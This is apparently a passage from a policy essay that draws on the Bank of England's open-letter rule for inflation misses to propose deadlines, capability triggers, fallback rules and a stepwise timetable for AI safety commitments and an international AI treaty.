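Since 1997 the governor of the Bank of England has had to write an open letter to the Chancellor whenever inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its target. The target is 2 per cent, so a rate of 3.1 per cent requires a letter but 3.0 per cent does not. Nobody has to decide whether a miss is serious enough to require a letter, and the inflation figure comes from the Office for National Statistics rather than the Bank.

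HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England* lists five things the governor's letter must cover. The table shows them alongside what Governor Andrew Bailey wrote on 30 April 2026, after inflation reached 3.3 per cent (Bailey, 2026).

| What the letter must cover | What Bailey wrote |
|---|---|
| Why inflation left the target, and the outlook | Conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices; inflation would average 3.1 per cent in the second quarter and 3.3 in the third |
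| What the Bank's rate-setting committee is doing | It had kept its interest rate at 3.75 per cent and was ready to act |
| When inflation should return to target | "in the medium term" |
| How the committee traded off inflation against output | A list of factors it considers, without saying how it had weighed them |
| How this meets the government's objectives | The Bank aims for 2 per cent in a way that supports growth and jobs |

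Bailey explained the causes of the miss precisely, citing a rise in the price of petrol from 130 to about 157 pence a litre, but he was vague about when the miss would end, so nobody could later hold him to a date.

The governor's letter comes out with the minutes of the committee's next meeting after the inflation figure appears, which gives members time to agree on a response. HM Treasury (2024) also gave the governor seven days to write if the figure came out between the start of a meeting and the publication of its minutes. If inflation is still more than a point off target after three months, the governor must write again.

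#### What the letters achieve

No known study isolates the effect of the letters. The harshest verdict comes from the economist Andrew Lilico, writing for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank (2017). People at first expected a letter to be a serious matter that might lead the Chancellor to criticise the Bank or even dismiss committee members. Inflation stayed so close to target that no governor had to write one until April 2007. Governors then wrote 22 in ten years, and by Lilico's account no Chancellor criticised the Bank in response to any of them.

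The letters have since become more routine. In March 2023, when inflation was above 10 per cent, the Chancellor described the exchange as the seventh in a row about inflation above target (*Letter from the Governor to the Chancellor*, 2023). In April 2026 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, replied on the day Bailey wrote, thanking him and acknowledging his projection (HM Treasury, *CPI inflation*, 2026). They exchanged letters again that September (Bank of England, *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation*, 2026).

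Lilico treats the lack of punishment as proof of failure, but the Treasury presents the letters as a means of transparency and accountability. A Chancellor who punished the Bank for an oil shock would also be punishing it for something outside its control. A Federal Reserve working paper co-written by the economist Frederic Mishkin credits inflation targeting with anchoring inflation and argues that communication about the outlook promotes accountability, but it is judging the whole system, of which the letters are a small part.

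Data on inflation expectations don't settle the question. British expectations were less well anchored after 2003, the period in which governors began writing letters, but governors write them after misses, so comparing periods with and without letters mostly compares bad years with good ones. Expectations held during the inflation surge after 2020, when the governor wrote repeatedly, but they also held in other countries. A better test would compare months when inflation came in at 3.0 per cent with months when it came in at 3.1, because the economy would be nearly the same but only the higher figure would require a letter. There may be too few such months to learn much.

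AI companies could easily copy the format. A chief executive who missed a published safety date would have 30 days to write a letter explaining the cause, the response, the new date and what the company had prioritized instead. The last item is the most useful, because the company would have to admit if it had moved staff to a product launch. The letter would have to go to someone who could respond, such as a regulator. The new date would have to be a calendar date, since "in the medium term" would let a company keep giving explanations without ever setting a deadline.

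### Calendar dates and capability triggers

With a capability trigger, no one has to guess when AI will become dangerous. Suppose a government thinks a dangerous ability has a 20 per cent chance of appearing in each year from 2027 to 2030, and a 20 per cent chance of appearing later. If it requires safeguards from the start of 2029, there is a 40 per cent chance that they will come too late. If it requires them from the start of 2027, they will never be late, but there is a 20 per cent chance that companies will pay for them for at least four years before they are needed. A trigger would start the duty on time, provided that testers detected the ability as soon as it appeared.

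Triggers were common in company policies by December 2025, when METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve. Seven of the nine companies also stated conditions for halting development, and eight said when or how often they would test their models. A trigger without a testing schedule may never take effect, because a model could reach it without anyone knowing.

People may also disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. The policies METR collected measure biological risk against different baselines. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the model with having no generative AI at all and looks for added harm on a severe scale. Meta asks how far AI would "uniquely" make an attack possible. Suppose a new model helps a novice make a known pathogen, but no more than rival models already on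 sale do. It would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, but Meta could argue that it had not crossed Meta's.

Vague wording adds to the problem. OpenAI judged some of its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and two honest experts could disagree about whether a model had crossed that line. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that understanding of the risks is still changing. This is a fair reason to revise thresholds often, but qualitative wording also leaves the company free to interpret them when a product is ready to launch, a freedom the Bank of England does not have over the inflation figure.

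A developer can also remove a trigger before reaching it, as the four companies did when they weakened their pledges to pause. A date gives critics a regular occasion to complain, but a trigger may go unmentioned for years.

A trigger would be harder to dispute if whoever writes it published the test and the pass mark beforehand and had someone other than the developer run the test. The EU's code of practice requires companies to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

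Safeguards take time to build, so the trigger has to come early. If testers examine models every six months and safeguards take nine months to build, a model could pass the warning level just after one test, and the safeguards might not be ready until 15 months later. The warning level must therefore be one that models reach at least 15 months before they become dangerous. Choosing that level requires a forecast, so a trigger reduces the uncertainty about timing but does not remove it.

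### Combining dates, triggers and fallbacks

A date for the review and a trigger for the action can make up for each other's weaknesses. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, used a similar arrangement. Governments agreed to halve their use of certain chemicals and to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covered. By 1990 the evidence of damage had grown, and they agreed to phase out the main chemicals by 2000. The scheduled review brought governments back together, and the voting rule kept a single objector from blocking tighter limits. Agreeing on stricter limits was easier than it would be for AI, though, because chemical companies could make substitutes.

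A date can also act as a backstop for a trigger, as in the European Commission's rejected proposal for the AI Act's high-risk rules. The proposal's weakness was that the Commission would have judged a condition that depended partly on its own work. That is a reason to have someone else judge the condition, but not to avoid backstops.

An automatic fallback rule states in advance what will happen if the date passes without the outcome. Without one, a party must make its hardest decisions under pressure, when the date is close and the target is out of reach. *Japan* (2018), by an economist at the Dutch bank ING, lists the options at that point: move the date and lose credibility, drop the date but keep the target, as the Bank of Japan had just done, or drop both.

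Fallback rules do not guarantee agreement. In 2011 the US Congress gave a committee of both parties until 23 November to agree on ways to cut the deficit, and wrote about 1.2 trillion dollars of automatic cuts into law in case it failed. Both parties disliked those cuts, but the committee still did not agree. Congress postponed the cuts by two months, let them begin in March 2013 and later softened them. A fallback is most useful if its supporters would accept it as a second-best result, because it may well take effect.

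Stated exceptions work best when they are few and fixed. One permitted extension, like the emergency skips in Sharif and Shu's step-count study, might keep a government working after a delay instead of giving up on the treaty.

### A treaty demand rewritten

For example, the demand "governments must conclude a binding AI treaty by the end of 2029" makes nobody in particular responsible and depends on every state at once, and for three years nobody could tell whether governments were on course. The table breaks it into steps for a group of willing governments. The details are invented, but each step assigns someone a task.

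| Due | Who must act, and how | How a miss would show | What follows a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | At least ten governments sign the timetable, each naming a responsible minister | Fewer than ten names on the public list | The later dates lapse, and the organisers announce that support was too thin |
| 31 December 2027 | Each signatory pays its share of a drafting office and sends a full-time negotiator | The office publishes who has paid and who has sent someone | Governments in arrears lose their vote on the draft until they catch up |
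| 30 June 2028 | A technical panel publishes tests for three dangerous abilities, with pass marks | No tests, or tests without pass marks | The strictest thresholds that any major developer has published apply until the panel finishes |
| 31 March 2029 | The chair publishes a complete draft and marks the disputed passages | No draft, or missing chapters | The chair publishes an explanation within 30 days, and the vice-chairs publish their own draft 60 days later |
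| 31 December 2029 | Signatories vote, and two thirds can adopt the text | No vote, or too few votes in favour | Supporters apply the latest draft among themselves as a voluntary agreement and vote again within a year |

The agreement would have a trigger based on test results as well as dates. From July 2028, two public testing institutes would examine the leading models every six months. If both found that a model had passed one of the panel's tests, the signatories would meet within 30 days and decide by majority whether to restrict it in their own markets. If the institutes disagreed, a third would have 60 days to decide, and the developer would not release the model more widely until then. A false alarm could delay a developer's release by two months, but without this rule, a disagreement between experts could delay action for as long as it suited the developer.

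Each government could claim one six-month extension for its own duties, but only for a war, a natural disaster or a change of government that began after it signed. It would have to claim the extension before the deadline, and the other signatories would publish their decision on the claim. A second delay would count as a miss.

This version will probably produce more misses than the original demand. If each of the five steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of succeeding on time, the chance of all five doing so would be about one in three. But each miss would have a smaller and clearer meaning, as the Bayesian reasoning about seriousness shows. Suppose that observers are 60 per cent sure a government is serious, that serious governments meet a step under their own control 90 per cent of the time, and that unserious ones do so 40 per cent of the time. The table follows two governments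 through a failed treaty vote, using the earlier figures for a hard target, which serious governments miss 70 per cent of the time and unserious ones 95 per cent.

| | Belief that the government is serious |
|---|---|
| Single date, after the treaty fails | 53% |
| With steps, for a government that paid and sent a negotiator on time, after the treaty fails | 85% |
| With steps, for a government that did neither, after the treaty fails | 3% |

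Missing a single date leaves both governments looking equally doubtful, but with steps the diligent one ends up more credible than it started, which gives others a reason to work with it again. The figures exaggerate this gap by counting payment and staffing as separate evidence, when a government short of money may fail at both. An unserious government could also pay its share to look good and then vote against the text, since funding a drafting office is a smaller sacrifice than restricting a national AI company.

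The steps can't get every country to sign. The United States and China probably wouldn't at first, but testing institutes in other countries could still examine American and Chinese companies' public models, and the signatories could restrict sales in their own markets.

### The case for a blunt date

Some campaigners may reasonably prefer the original demand, because a single date fits in a headline more easily than a five-row table. Many of the prominent people who signed the call for AI red lines might not have read an annex about arrears. Japan's dated inflation promise also moved expectations more than its undated target had, although the asset purchases announced with it may explain the difference.

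Exceptions and explanations can also become a way to avoid keeping a commitment. Lilico complains that the Bank of England wrote letters instead of acting. He warns that excused misses add up, and points to the 1970s, when British governments repeatedly broke promises on inflation. When Margaret Thatcher promised to bring it down, unions and firms did not believe her. In October 1980 inflation was 15 per cent and falling, but wages had risen by 23 per cent over the previous year. Inflation fell below 4 per cent by 1983, but Lilico argues that by then workers had priced themselves out of jobs. Unemployment rose above three million and stayed there for 51 months. High interest rates and a world recession also destroyed jobs, so lost credibility probably did less damage than his account suggests.

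Vague exceptions hurt honest parties too. Suppose real emergencies stop 30 per cent of governments, serious or not, from meeting a date, and an observer is 60 per cent sure that a particular government is serious. If outsiders can check every claim, only governments with a real emergency can use the exception, so a claim leaves the observer 60 per cent sure. If nobody can check, perhaps 90 per cent of unserious governments will claim an emergency, while serious ones still do so only when it is real. A claim then lowers the observer's belief to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.36), or 33 per cent, even when the emergency was real.

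A blunt date is better when one party controls the outcome, anyone can see whether that party has delivered, and no likely event would excuse a delay. Publishing a safety framework meets all three conditions. A blunt date can also be better for a campaign that mainly wants attention and won't have to bargain with the same governments again.

Steps and exceptions suit a treaty, where many governments must act, some will face real obstacles, and the same people will be negotiating for years. They are worth having only if an outsider checks each party's claims and consequences apply automatically. Where neither is possible, an exception mostly helps parties that were never going to comply, and a plain date with a public record of who missed it would work better.

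A campaign can put the final date in its headline and publish the steps on the same day. The steps should lead up to the headline outcome, so that when a government completes one, people can see that it has made progress but has not finished. The red lines organisers' FAQ instead replaced their headline outcome with a smaller one.
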